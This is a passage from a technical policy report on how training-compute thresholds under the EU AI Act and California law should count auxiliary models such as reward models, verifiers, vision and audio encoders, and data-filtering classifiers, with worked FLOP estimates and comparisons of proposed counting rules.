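| Reusable filter: own training | Left out | Counts unless the filter is open |
| Reusable filter: running | Left out | Counts unless the filtered data is open |

The arguments for and against counting mostly concern work that a developer finished before the training loop began. The proposals disagree about that work but agree on how to treat everything inside the loop.

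### Does auxiliary compute add capability?

The simplest reason to count auxiliary models is that they make the main model better. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 by Epoch AI with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, makes this case for reward models. Building a reward model can involve generating millions of answers, and the quality of its scores determines what the main model gains from reinforcement learning. The article cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems from three companies reached gold-medal level. OpenAI's researchers credited their result partly to a "universal verifier" and reward models.

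But the essay also contains the best evidence against simply adding the FLOP together. Its authors compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that they believe OpenAI built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. o1-high also uses more compute on each answer. Their best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and they think the same amount of additional pretraining would have made almost no difference.

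If some FLOP are worth that much more than others, a large verifier may not produce a large gain. A developer that replaced a verifier with test cases, as DeepSeek-AI did for tasks that are easy to check, would report less compute and might well get a better model. The essay acknowledges that nobody understands well how each use of compute contributes to capability, or how the uses interact.

This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Pretraining FLOP also differ in how much capability they add, since better data gets more out of each one, yet every threshold counts them. As the paper notes, a compute metric could identify models that deserve scrutiny without predicting exactly how capable they are. A rough total is good enough for that if it includes the large items. The argument from capability is therefore a good reason to count an auxiliary model that uses a tenth of the main model's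 compute, but not to track down one that uses a thousandth.

Epoch AI's own estimates are narrower. According to a footnote in the essay, they add pretraining and post-training compute without weighting either, and exclude ancillary uses such as synthetic data generation. They therefore probably also exclude the compute used to run separate verifiers.

### Can anyone attribute it to one model?

Erben and colleagues think the training compute of auxiliary models can't be fully attributed. Even if every developer disclosed its whole pipeline, it would be very hard to work out how much the compute used to train an auxiliary model had improved the data that model produced. If someone did measure an improvement, such as a few points on a benchmark, they couldn't reliably convert it into a share of the FLOP. Missing information makes attribution harder still. For example, UltraFeedback, a dataset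 of rated answers, was built with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute.

Dividing the compute among users does not solve the problem. If ten projects shared a reward model with 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP of inherited compute, each could report a tenth of it, or about 1% of the example model's total. The reported training compute of all ten models would then fall if an eleventh project adopted the same reward model, even though the ten models had not changed.

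The upstream rule avoids this by counting the full amount toward every project that uses a private resource. Counting the same FLOP ten times would distort an estimate of the world's total training compute, but a threshold applies to each model separately, so double counting does no harm there. Oddly, though, a team that borrows a partner's private reward model for a day reports as much inherited compute as the team that built it.

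The same question comes up with distillation. In *GPAI Consultation*, its 2025 reply to the Commission, the research institute FIZ Karlsruhe asked whether the compute for a large teacher model, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, should also count toward the small models trained from it. The Commission decided that it should not.

None of this affects the compute used to run auxiliary models. A log of scored tokens shows which main model wrote the answers, so the developer can assign the compute to that model without measuring any gain in capability.

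The problem also disappears if the rule applies to companies rather than models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company record all its compute by type of workload, so that outsiders could check whether it had slowed its capabilities research. A reward model that serves five main models would appear in such a record once. However, the AI Act and California's law both set thresholds for individual models. A company-wide record could supply data for those counts, but the laws would still need a rule for assigning shared compute to each model.

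### Does leaving it out invite gaming?

If a rule ignores some kinds of compute, developers have a reason to shift work to those kinds. Casper and colleagues are especially concerned about distillation. A developer could train a very large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and report only the compute used to train the smaller one. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute.

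A developer would find this harder to do with a reward model, at least through the reward model's own training. Suppose the example model's developer had planned a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and wanted to shift 5 × 10^23 of it into a reward model with 50 billion parameters. To use that much compute, the reward model would have to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens of rated answers. That is about 11,000 times the amount of text in the Tülu preference-training run, and rated answers are expensive to collect.

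A developer could hide work much more easily in running compute. A verifier with 50 billion parameters would use 5 × 10^23 FLOP if it processed 25,000 tokens for each of the example's 200 million rollouts. Each rollout is 20,000 tokens long, so the verifier would only have to read it and write 5,000 tokens. A rule that exempted running compute would therefore leave a large gap. Both calculations assume that a FLOP in the auxiliary model can replace one in the main model, which overstates how useful the hidden compute would be to the developer.

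A company could also abuse the treatment of inherited compute by pretraining a huge model, keeping it private, and using it only as a judge. Under the likely reading of the EU annex, the company would count the compute used for judging but not for pretraining the judge. The upstream rule would count both.

Erben and colleagues recognize that any definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply on paper, but they are more willing to wait for evidence. They recommend counting only the compute of the largest model when a developer combines several existing models into one. They admit that this could let a developer hide FLOP in the smaller models, but they see no sign so far that this would become common, and they suggest that regulators reconsider if it does. They also worry that a threshold puts pressure on developers to avoid methods that use a lot of compute now but could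 prove valuable later. Careful verification might be one of these methods.

People who want to slow AI development have run into the same problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company bound only by such a limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they treat uses that need little compute as negligible.

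A similar policy for auxiliary models would count large amounts of compute when in doubt and ignore small amounts. This policy would be stricter than the study's test, which can leave out the pretraining of a very large private judge, and would take less work than tracing everything upstream.

### Does tracking it cost more than it tells?

Industry objected to the EU's draft rules partly on practical grounds. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute for synthetic data. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the company's entry on the AI Act in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024).

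Microsoft argued that a synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training data in full, so the compute used to generate it has no direct connection to what the model learns from. It also wrote that isolating the compute behind the portions developers do use is "technically infeasible". In the same paper, Microsoft called training compute "readily trackable", because providers will need it anyway to work out energy consumption. These statements are compatible, since a company can know its total compute without knowing how much of it went into each document.

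The Commission kept the requirement to count compute used to generate non-public synthetic data in its final guidelines, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) dates to 18 July, less than four weeks after Microsoft's letter. But the final rule also counts discarded samples, which removes much of the difficulty, because a developer can log the whole generation job instead of tracing the compute behind each sample it keeps. The amounts can also be too large to ignore. The Epoch AI essay puts data generation for Microsoft's phi-4 model at around 25% of its pretraining compute, although it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example.

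At least one developer has since shown that it can track a judge's running compute too, and has included it in a calculation based on the EU annex, as the general rule suggests it should. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, gives their training compute by the EU's hardware method. Each reinforcement-learning stage had 32 Nvidia B200 chips set aside for a language model that scored answers, and the developers counted those chips as a separate block for the full length of the stage.

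*RSIMed* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for medical models in which one auxiliary model proposes tasks and another judges the answers. Both run on a server that does not log their tokens, so the researchers assumed 10,000 tokens for each accepted task and 1,600 for each rollout. On those assumptions, the two auxiliary models account for about a quarter of the estimated compute. If they processed twice as many tokens, the total would be about 25% higher, which is close to the EU's 30% margin. A token counter on the server would have removed most of this uncertainty.

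Chip-hours are an imperfect substitute for a FLOP count. *RSIMed* reports about 325 B200 GPU-hours for every 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 85 trillion operations per second per chip, which is less than a tenth of the peak speed of the older H100. For a run like this one, an estimate from chip-hours that assumed 50% utilisation would be more than five times too high.

Excluding compute also takes work, because a provider that leaves out reward-model training has to separate it from everything else on the cluster. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding specific techniques for this reason, although their own two questions exclude several.

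Some costs would remain even with better logging. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would burden developers and raise information-security concerns. A full account of a private verifier could reveal its size and how heavily the developer relies on it. Company-wide figures reveal less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes data on how the company allocates its compute, which suggests that large developers already keep records by broad category. Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing could keep the error in such records to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. But a company-wide category such as research and development does not show how many tokens a verifier processed for a particular model.

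Many auxiliary models do not need detailed records. If a reward model with 8 billion parameters read all 4 trillion tokens of the example model's rollouts once, it would use 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.7% of the total. A developer can record that figure as an upper bound without tracking the compute in detail. Detailed tracking is worthwhile when the auxiliary model is about as large as the main one, or when the main model is as close to a threshold as the example model.

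## Vision and audio encoders

An encoder's weights, unlike those of most auxiliary models, normally end up inside the main model, so the case for counting its training compute is stronger than for a reward model. For a model the size of the example, all of an image encoder's training comes to about 1% of pretraining compute. In small multimodal models, the encoders' share can reach a tenth. Counting rules differ on how to treat downloaded encoders, which many open models use.

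### Matching pictures to captions

An image encoder cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a token. Developers usually train it on pictures and captions from the web. OpenAI's CLIP made this method popular in 2021, and Google's SigLIP later changed how the method measures errors. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes SigLIP's successor, which Google released in four sizes.

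The method uses two networks, called towers. The image tower turns a picture into a vector, and the text tower does the same for a caption. Each training step takes about 32,000 pictures with their captions and pairs every picture with every caption, for a total of about a billion pairs. The towers learn to produce similar vectors for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for all other pairs. Comparing two vectors takes very little arithmetic, so nearly all the compute goes into running the towers.

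The formula for language models works here too, with patches in place of words. The So400m size of SigLIP 2 has about 400 million parameters in its image tower and splits each picture into 256 tokens. Training covers 40 billion examples, drawn from 10 billion different images:

6 × 400 × 10^6 × 256 × 40 × 10^9 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 0.3% of the example model's pretraining compute. Running the same images through the example model would take 125 times as much, or 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers use a small network for most of the learning about images.

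### The parts developers throw away

The calculation above covers only the image tower. In the So400m size, the text tower has the same shape but processes at most 64 tokens per caption. It therefore adds a quarter as much compute, about 0.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer building a multimodal model discards the text tower because the language model already processes text.

SigLIP 2 also trains a decoder that writes captions and locates objects from the image tower's output, which helps the image tower pick up printed text and the positions of objects. Google does not release the decoder. It has half as many layers as the text tower, and those layers have roughly 200 million weights. The decoder makes three passes for each picture, and every token also goes through a final matrix that scores all 256,000 vocabulary entries. *Close the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* (2026) gives the width of the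 network's vectors as 1,152, so the matrix has about 295 million weights, more than the rest of the decoder. If each pass covers 64 tokens, training the decoder takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost as much as training the image tower.

During the last fifth of training, the image tower also learns from a slowly changing copy of itself. The copy processes a full picture, which takes 2N FLOP per token. The tower trains on the same picture with half the patches hidden (6N) and on eight partial views. If those eight views together contain as many patches as one full picture, they take another 6N. The total is then 14N per token, which adds 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP over 8 billion pictures.

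| Part of SigLIP 2 So400m training | In the finished multimodal model? | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Image tower, matching captions | Yes | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Text tower | No | 0.6 × 10^22 |
| Captioning decoder | No | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Image tower, learning from its own copy | Yes | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| Total | | 6.5 × 10^22 |

The full recipe therefore takes about 2.6 times as much compute as the simple formula gives, or 0.9% of the example model's pretraining compute. The decoder and self-copying figures are rough because they depend on assumed lengths, but calculating an encoder's compute from its published size and image count will probably give too low a figure.

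### Turning hours of sound into tokens

Audio encoders are usually trained to transcribe speech. Software converts the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The encoder turns the spectrogram into tokens, a decoder turns the tokens into text, and both networks are trained to reduce the errors in the transcript. OpenAI's Whisper, which many audio models have reused, was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026).

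Alibaba's Qwen Team replaced Whisper with its own audio encoder. The team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives the three numbers needed to estimate the encoder's training compute: 650 million parameters, 20 million hours of audio, and 12.5 tokens per second.

20 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 × 12.5 = 9 × 10^11 tokens

6 × 650 × 10^6 × 9 × 10^11 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 0.05% of the example model's pretraining compute, if the encoder processed each recording once. *Whisper-AuT*, which adapts Whisper's existing weights, says that training such an encoder from scratch requires massive compute. That may be true for a small research team, but the amount is a very small share of a frontier model's total.

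The number of hours is uncertain, because the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), on a speech-recognition model from the same team, gives about 40 million hours for a training stage that it calls identical to Qwen3-Omni's. The newer encoder in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) was also trained on 40 million hours of audio, but each of its output tokens covers 160 milliseconds, twice as long as before, so the token count is again 9 × 10^11.

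Producing the transcripts also takes compute. The speech-recognition model Qwen3-ASR generated those for Qwen3.5-Omni. If the team used the 1.7-billion-parameter version and it processed 12.5 tokens per second of audio, labelling 40 million hours took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the estimate for training the Qwen3-Omni encoder. If the transcripts are private, this compute would count under the EU's rule on synthetic data.

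### Joining the encoder to a language model

An adapter connects the encoder to the language model, and many adapters also merge neighbouring patches. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), each two-by-two block of patches becomes one token, so the encoder processes four patches for every token the language model receives. Published token counts often include only the language model's tokens. For example, *VTCBench* (2025) lists 784 tokens for an 896 × 896 pixel image in Qwen3-VL, but the encoder processes 3,136 patches.

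The least invasive way to join the networks is to freeze both and train only the adapter, as Qwen3-VL does for its first 67 billion tokens. If the example model did the same, its frozen language model would take 4N FLOP per token, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in total, while the frozen encoder would take at most 2 × 10^20. Nearly all the compute for training the tiny adapter would therefore be in the language model, and an ordinary count of the main model's operations would include it. *Close the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* instead puts the adapter before a frozen encoder, so the encoder takes 4N rather than 2N.

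A developer can also train the adapter and the language model together on top of a finished encoder, as in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026). That project splits a large picture into as many as 12 tiles plus a thumbnail, each with 729 encoder tokens. Running a frozen So400m encoder on one such picture takes up to 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP, about 12 times the compute needed to train the image tower on one small picture during SigLIP 2's main training stage.

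After the adapter stage, Qwen3-VL's developers unfreeze the whole model and train it on about 2.1 trillion tokens of text, images and video. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean model whose encoder comes from Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-VL and stays unfrozen throughout so that it learns from Korean material. Qwen3-Omni's developers add an intermediate stage, in which they keep the language model frozen and train first the adapters and then the encoders. In earlier Qwen models, the encoder and adapter were trained together at this point. The team stopped doing this because the encoder might learn to compensate for the frozen language model's limits and become worse at perception.

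Joint training counts under every rule, but the encoder's operations are easy to miss because 6 × N × D leaves them out when N is the language model's parameter count. With four patches per image token, a 400-million-parameter encoder adds the equivalent of 1.6 billion parameters for each image token, or 3% for the example model. If 2 trillion of the model's 25 trillion tokens came from images, the encoder would add 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

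The simple formula is less reliable at high resolution, because attention takes more compute per patch as the number of patches grows. *GroundAnything* (2026) reuses the encoder of Kimi K3, which has 401 million parameters in 27 layers, and allows up to 4,096 patches per picture. At that limit, if every patch attends to every other, attention takes about 680 million operations per patch on a forward pass. The weights take about 800 million, so a count based on weights alone would miss nearly half of the compute. At SigLIP 2's 256 patches, it would miss only about 4%.

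### Doing without an encoder

Some developers train one network on text and images from the start, with no separate encoder. This makes counting simple, since all the compute is in the main model's run. But the main model then has to learn about images itself, which takes much more compute per token than training a separate encoder would.

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) suggests that this learning is uneven. The study compares a model's error when given the real picture with its error when given a uniform image instead. In the largest setting with results, the real picture cut the error on captions from 3.32 to 2.58, but on charts the error was slightly higher with the real picture (3.76) than with the uniform image (3.72). These results are early and the runs were small by frontier standards, but they give a reason to expect that leaving out the encoder moves compute into the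 main model rather than saving it.

### How large the encoder's share can get

The image encoders in recent open models are mostly similar in size. Qwen3-VL uses the 400-million-parameter version of SigLIP 2 (So400m) by default, and a 300-million-parameter version for its two smallest models. *VTCBench* traces the encoder in Kimi-VL, an earlier Kimi model, to the 400-million-parameter version of the first SigLIP. The larger InternVL models are an exception and have used an encoder of about 6 billion parameters.

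A comparison of vision encoders helps explain why most developers use small ones. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks versions of SigLIP 2 in the top nine places. With the same language model and image size, increasing the encoder from 400 million to 1 billion parameters raised the average score from 53.1 to 54.3. Keeping the smaller encoder and increasing the image size from 384 to 512 pixels raised the score from 53.1 to 55.0, with a smaller increase in compute.

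The largest encoder in the table below is Google's ViT-22B, a historical model from 2023. Google trained it to label images, so it had no text tower, and it processed about 12 billion images in training. All the figures use the simple formula.

| Encoder | Parameters | Tokens seen | FLOP | Share of the example's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder | 650 million | 0.9 trillion | 3.5 × 10^21 | 0.05% |
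| SigLIP 2 L | 303 million | 10.2 trillion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 0.25% |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 400 million | 10.2 trillion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 1 billion | 10.2 trillion | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| ViT-22B | 22 billion | 3.1 trillion | 4.1 × 10^23 | 5.4% |

Training an encoder like ViT-22B would close nearly half the gap between the example model's compute and the EU threshold. Training an encoder of InternVL's size on as many image tokens as SigLIP 2 would take almost as much compute, 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

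The encoders' share of training compute grows when the language model is small. Qwen3-Omni's language model uses 3 billion parameters per token and takes about 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP in the main joint stage. If all the tokens that the report lists under images, video and audio came from the encoders, the encoders would take another 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just under a quarter of the stage's total. The true figure is lower because those categories also contain captions and transcripts.

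The encoders' share is smaller still when all of the model's training is counted. Alibaba pretrained the underlying language model on about 36 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With the joint stage and the encoders' earlier training added, the encoders account for about 6% of the total, or 11% with SigLIP 2's full recipe. That 11% is the largest share these published figures support, and the model used less than a tenth of the compute at the EU's threshold.

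### A downloaded encoder under each rule

Suppose the example model's developer downloads SigLIP 2 So400m, attaches it to the model and trains the two together. Google used up to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train the encoder. The European Commission and Epoch AI count that compute. The Frontier Model Forum also counts it, because the developer trains the encoder and model together.

Casper and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, because their upstream rule exempts open resources that a developer gets free from others. This makes the total depend on who trained the encoder. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Alibaba trained the encoder for Qwen2.5-VL from scratch, then switched to SigLIP 2 for Qwen3-VL. Under the upstream rule, that switch removed the encoder's initial training from Alibaba's count. The rule also exempts HyperCLOVA's developer from counting the initial training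 of the Qwen2.5-VL encoder, which Alibaba had to count.

The exemption is less clear for Google's own use of SigLIP 2. If Google builds the encoder into a new model, it does not come "from others", so the exemption should not apply. But the proposal excludes a developer's own open releases from the exemption only if they came out in the previous six months, which implies that older ones are exempt.

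Erben and colleagues give two rules that could apply to a language model with a downloaded encoder. For a multimodal model made by fusing separately trained models, they add up the training compute of all the parts. For a model that starts from existing weights, they recommend counting only the largest of the models it draws on, which would exclude the encoder's earlier training because the language model is far larger. The first rule fits better, since they wrote it for multimodal models and an encoder adds an ability that the language model lacked.

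California's definition, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises, does not settle whether Google's earlier run counts.

| Rule | Encoder downloaded from another developer | The developer's own private encoder |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Counts | Counts |
| Epoch AI | Counts | Counts |
| Frontier Model Forum | Counts if joint training follows | Counts if joint training follows |
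| Casper and colleagues | Left out if open | Counts |
| Erben and colleagues, sum of the parts | Counts | Counts |
| Erben and colleagues, largest part only | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| California | Unclear | Unclear |

For the example model, the disagreement amounts to at most 7% of the gap between the model's training compute and the EU threshold. It would affect whether the model crosses the threshold only if compute from other auxiliary models had already filled the rest of the gap.

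### Reused encoders and discarded towers

The four larger Qwen3-VL models start from the same SigLIP 2 So400m encoder, and Qwen3-Omni takes its image encoder from Qwen3-VL. Under the EU's rule, the compute total for each of these models has to include all of SigLIP 2's training. As with a shared reward model, this double counting is not a problem for a threshold that applies to individual models.

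The training compute of a reused encoder is harder to count if the encoder was already trained jointly with another language model. Suppose the example model's developer took the encoder from the largest Qwen3-VL model, which uses 22 billion parameters per token. The encoder's own operations took at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP over the 2.1 trillion tokens of joint training. But the error signal that trained the encoder had to pass through the language model, and the whole joint run took about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of that compute trained a language model that the new developer does not use.

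The Commission's rule counts the compute "used to train the combined model weights", which could mean either amount. Counting only the encoder's own operations seems more sensible. Otherwise, a project such as *GroundAnything*, which joins Kimi K3's encoder to a language model of 4 billion parameters, might have to count a large part of the compute from a frontier training run because it uses an encoder a tenth the size of that language model. A developer that takes this view should document it as an assumption.

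A similar question arises under the EU rules for the discarded text tower. Its weights never enter the main model, so a provider could call it an auxiliary model and leave out its training. But the image tower needs the text tower's output, which takes 2N of the 6N, so that part would count. The other 4N only train the text tower itself and would be exempt. With a captioning decoder, the image tower also learns from an error signal passed back through the decoder, so 4N would count and only 2N would be exempt.

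Splitting the operations like this would remove about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.16% of the example model's pretraining. That reduction hardly justifies the extra work, and the argument for splitting is weak because there would have been no training signal without these networks. Erben and colleagues count both networks in full when two models learn from each other, as the two towers do. The simplest defensible approach is to count the encoder's whole training run, including the discarded parts. A developer that downloaded the encoder may have to estimate the compute for those parts from the published recipe.

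## Data-filtering classifiers

Filtering the pretraining data with a small classifier usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the main model. This can rise to 10% or more if a model with several billion parameters reads the whole raw corpus. Unlike an encoder, the classifier never becomes part of the main model, so nearly all of its compute goes to inference.

### Grading a sample and scoring the rest

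*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which the researchers used to build FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset of educational web pages. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier to predict the grades, using 410,000 of the pages and keeping the rest for testing. The classifier scored the whole FineWeb corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and the researchers kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens.

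The classifier is a linear formula on top of an embedding model, a network of roughly 100 million parameters that turns a page into a vector. The team froze the embedding model and trained only the formula, so training took less compute than 6N per token. A developer can save more compute by storing each page's vector and reusing it in every round of training.

Suppose the example model's developer follows the same steps with 500,000 graded documents of 1,000 tokens each and a raw corpus of 50 trillion tokens, twice the size of the final training set. The table is based on the cautious assumption that the whole classifier is trained.

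| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Share of the example's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70-billion-parameter model grades the sample | 2 × 70 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^8 | 7 × 10^19 | 0.001% |
| A 100-million-parameter classifier trains on the grades | 6 × 10^8 × 5 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^17 | Under 0.00001% |
| The classifier scores the raw corpus | 2 × 10^8 × 5 × 10^13 | 10^22 | 0.13% |
| Alternative: an 8-billion-parameter model reads the raw corpus | 2 × 8 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^23 | 11% |

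Scoring takes over 100 times as much compute as grading, even though the grader is 700 times larger than the classifier, because the classifier reads 100,000 times as much text. A developer can therefore estimate the total from the scoring step alone. With F for the filter's parameters and R for the number of raw tokens, the filter's share is:

(2 × F × R) ÷ (6 × N × D) = ⅓ × (F ÷ N) × (R ÷ D)

The ratio R ÷ D depends on how much text the filter rejects. It is 2 in the example, but FineWeb-Edu's filter processed 11.5 tokens for each one it kept. If the example's developer filtered that strictly and still wanted 25 trillion different tokens, the small classifier's share would rise to 0.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model's to 61%. This would require a raw corpus of almost 290 trillion tokens, so a developer that filters this strictly is more likely to repeat documents, which lowers both shares.

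### Counting words instead of running a network

Some classifiers use almost no compute. The fastText method stores a vector for each word and each short sequence of words, averages the vectors for a document, and applies a linear formula to the average. *DataComp-LM* (2024) used fastText to build the DCLM-Baseline dataset, without a large model to grade pages. The classifier's positive training examples were instructions with answers from an existing dataset and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Using pairs of words as well as single words raised one benchmark score from 40.0 to 41.0.

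Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, used fastText with vectors of 256 numbers and sequences of up to three words. Each token then adds about three vectors to the average, which takes about 770 additions. Processing 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, less than the compute for grading the sample. Wang and colleagues report that 80 CPUs can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours, while a neural classifier needs about 6,000 hours on an H100.

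Classifiers that use little compute can be almost as good as larger ones. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) replaced the FineWeb-Edu classifier with a fastText version of comparable accuracy. *Olmo 3*'s developers used fastText to classify both quality and topic, after training it to imitate larger topic classifiers. With 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, they could divide their corpus into 480 parts and choose how much of each to use.

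### Having a language model read every document

In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to label each document with 18 properties at once, including reasoning depth, commercial bias and the presence of personal data. The largest model scored 0.779 for agreement with the reference labels, higher than Gemini-3-Flash. The smallest scored 0.729 with less than a sixth of the largest model's compute per token.

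Commercial models are too expensive to use for labelling an entire pretraining corpus. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million, and instead trains classifiers on a labelled sample.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that Yandex, the Russian technology company, trained classifiers with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on the same labels. The two were about equally accurate overall but ranked documents differently. Adding the documents that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent benchmark gains, which suggested that the smaller one had been rejecting useful text.

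Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Filtering could easily have used more compute than pretraining, because Yandex's main model has only about 3 billion active parameters. Training it takes 18 billion FLOP per token, while running an 8-billion-parameter classifier takes 16 billion.

The team built a cascade instead. A very light classifier on CPUs discards the least promising documents, a 0.5-billion-parameter model discards more, and the largest model processes only about 5% of the corpus. The cascade keeps about 95% of the relevant documents and cuts compute by more than a factor of ten. For the example model's 50 trillion raw tokens, the largest classifier would use 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Even if the 0.5-billion-parameter model processed every token, the total would be 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.2% of pretraining compute.

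*Edu-QuRating* (2026) similarly saves compute by running a 4-billion-parameter rater only on text that an earlier filter had selected. It scored 322 million documents and kept 16% of them.

### When grading and testing cost more than scoring

The compute used for grading is not always negligible. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), an open dataset of 24 trillion tokens, Essential AI used a 32-billion-parameter model to label 104.6 million documents, over 200 times as many as in the usual procedure. The model labelled each document's subject, page type and several kinds of quality, writing an average of 791 tokens per document. With about 1,000 input tokens per document, one labelling pass took around 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

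Essential AI then trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 82 billion tokens of labelled documents (2.5 × 10^20 FLOP) and ran it on the whole dataset (2.5 × 10^22 FLOP). Grading took about half as much compute as scoring. Much of the grading was probably unnecessary for training the classifier, since the developers found that 12 billion tokens gave similar accuracy.

Choosing a filter can take more compute than running it. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 small models to test their design choices, including how to extract text and remove duplicates. The tests took about 80,000 H100-hours, 13 times as many as scoring FineWeb for educational value.

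Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), who built Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, thought that earlier filters discarded too much text for long training runs. They combined DCLM's fastText classifier with two built like FineWeb-Edu's, each using grades from a different large model. They gave each document the highest of its three scores and sorted the documents into 20 groups.

Testing how useful each group was meant training a partly finished 8-billion-parameter model on 50 billion more tokens, about a third of them from that group. Twenty such runs take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the two neural classifiers on the 4.4 trillion tokens of crawled text takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about one twenty-fifth as much.

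Wang and colleagues reduced the compute needed for this kind of test. Training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100-hours, while adding the candidate data near the end of an existing model's training takes about 110. The second figure excludes the compute used to train the existing model on 1.1 trillion tokens, so a team without such a model would need to run about a dozen tests before the method saved compute overall.

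Because the EU's annex exempts this kind of research, a developer should log it separately from scoring.

### Chip-hours exaggerate small classifiers

The first four rows of the table compare reported chip time with operation counts. The FLOP figures are based on the assumption that the classifier reads every token once.

| Pipeline | What reads the text | Amount of text | Reported chip time | Estimated FLOP |
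|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | fastText | 15 trillion tokens | 80 CPUs for 1,000 hours | 10^16 |
| Penedo and colleagues | About 100 million parameters | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 H100-hours | 3 × 10^21 |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 0.5 billion parameters | 24 trillion tokens | 90,000 MI300X-hours | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Idahl and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | 500 million documents | 13,800 A100-hours | Up to 8 × 10^21 |
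| Example model, small classifier | 100 million parameters | 50 trillion tokens | None | 10^22 |

For FineWeb-Edu, the hardware formula with 50% utilisation gives 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, more than three times the estimate from counting operations. Small networks use large chips inefficiently. Idahl and colleagues found that an H100 took 12.4 hours to process a million documents with the 4-billion-parameter model and 7.0 hours with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, although the larger model does nearly seven times as much arithmetic. The smaller model reached at most a tenth of the chip's peak speed.

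### When an expensive selector repays its cost

A better filter may let a developer train on less data, but the compute it uses could have paid for more training. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested this trade-off by putting both costs under one budget:

cost of training on the chosen data + cost of scoring all candidates ≤ budget

They fine-tuned more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on between 2.5% and 100% of a pool of about 100 million tokens. The aim was to do well on a particular task, such as a test of general knowledge or reasoning. They compared random selection with four methods:

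- BM25 looks for words that the candidate shares with examples of the task.
- Embedding selection compares the vectors that a small network produces for each text.
- Perplexity selection has a 7-billion-parameter language model read each candidate and measures how well it predicts the text.
- LESS, a gradient method, estimates how much training on a candidate would reduce the model's error on the task. It needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass.

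The last two columns of the table compare the compute used for selection with the compute needed to train on the whole pool once, at 6N per token.

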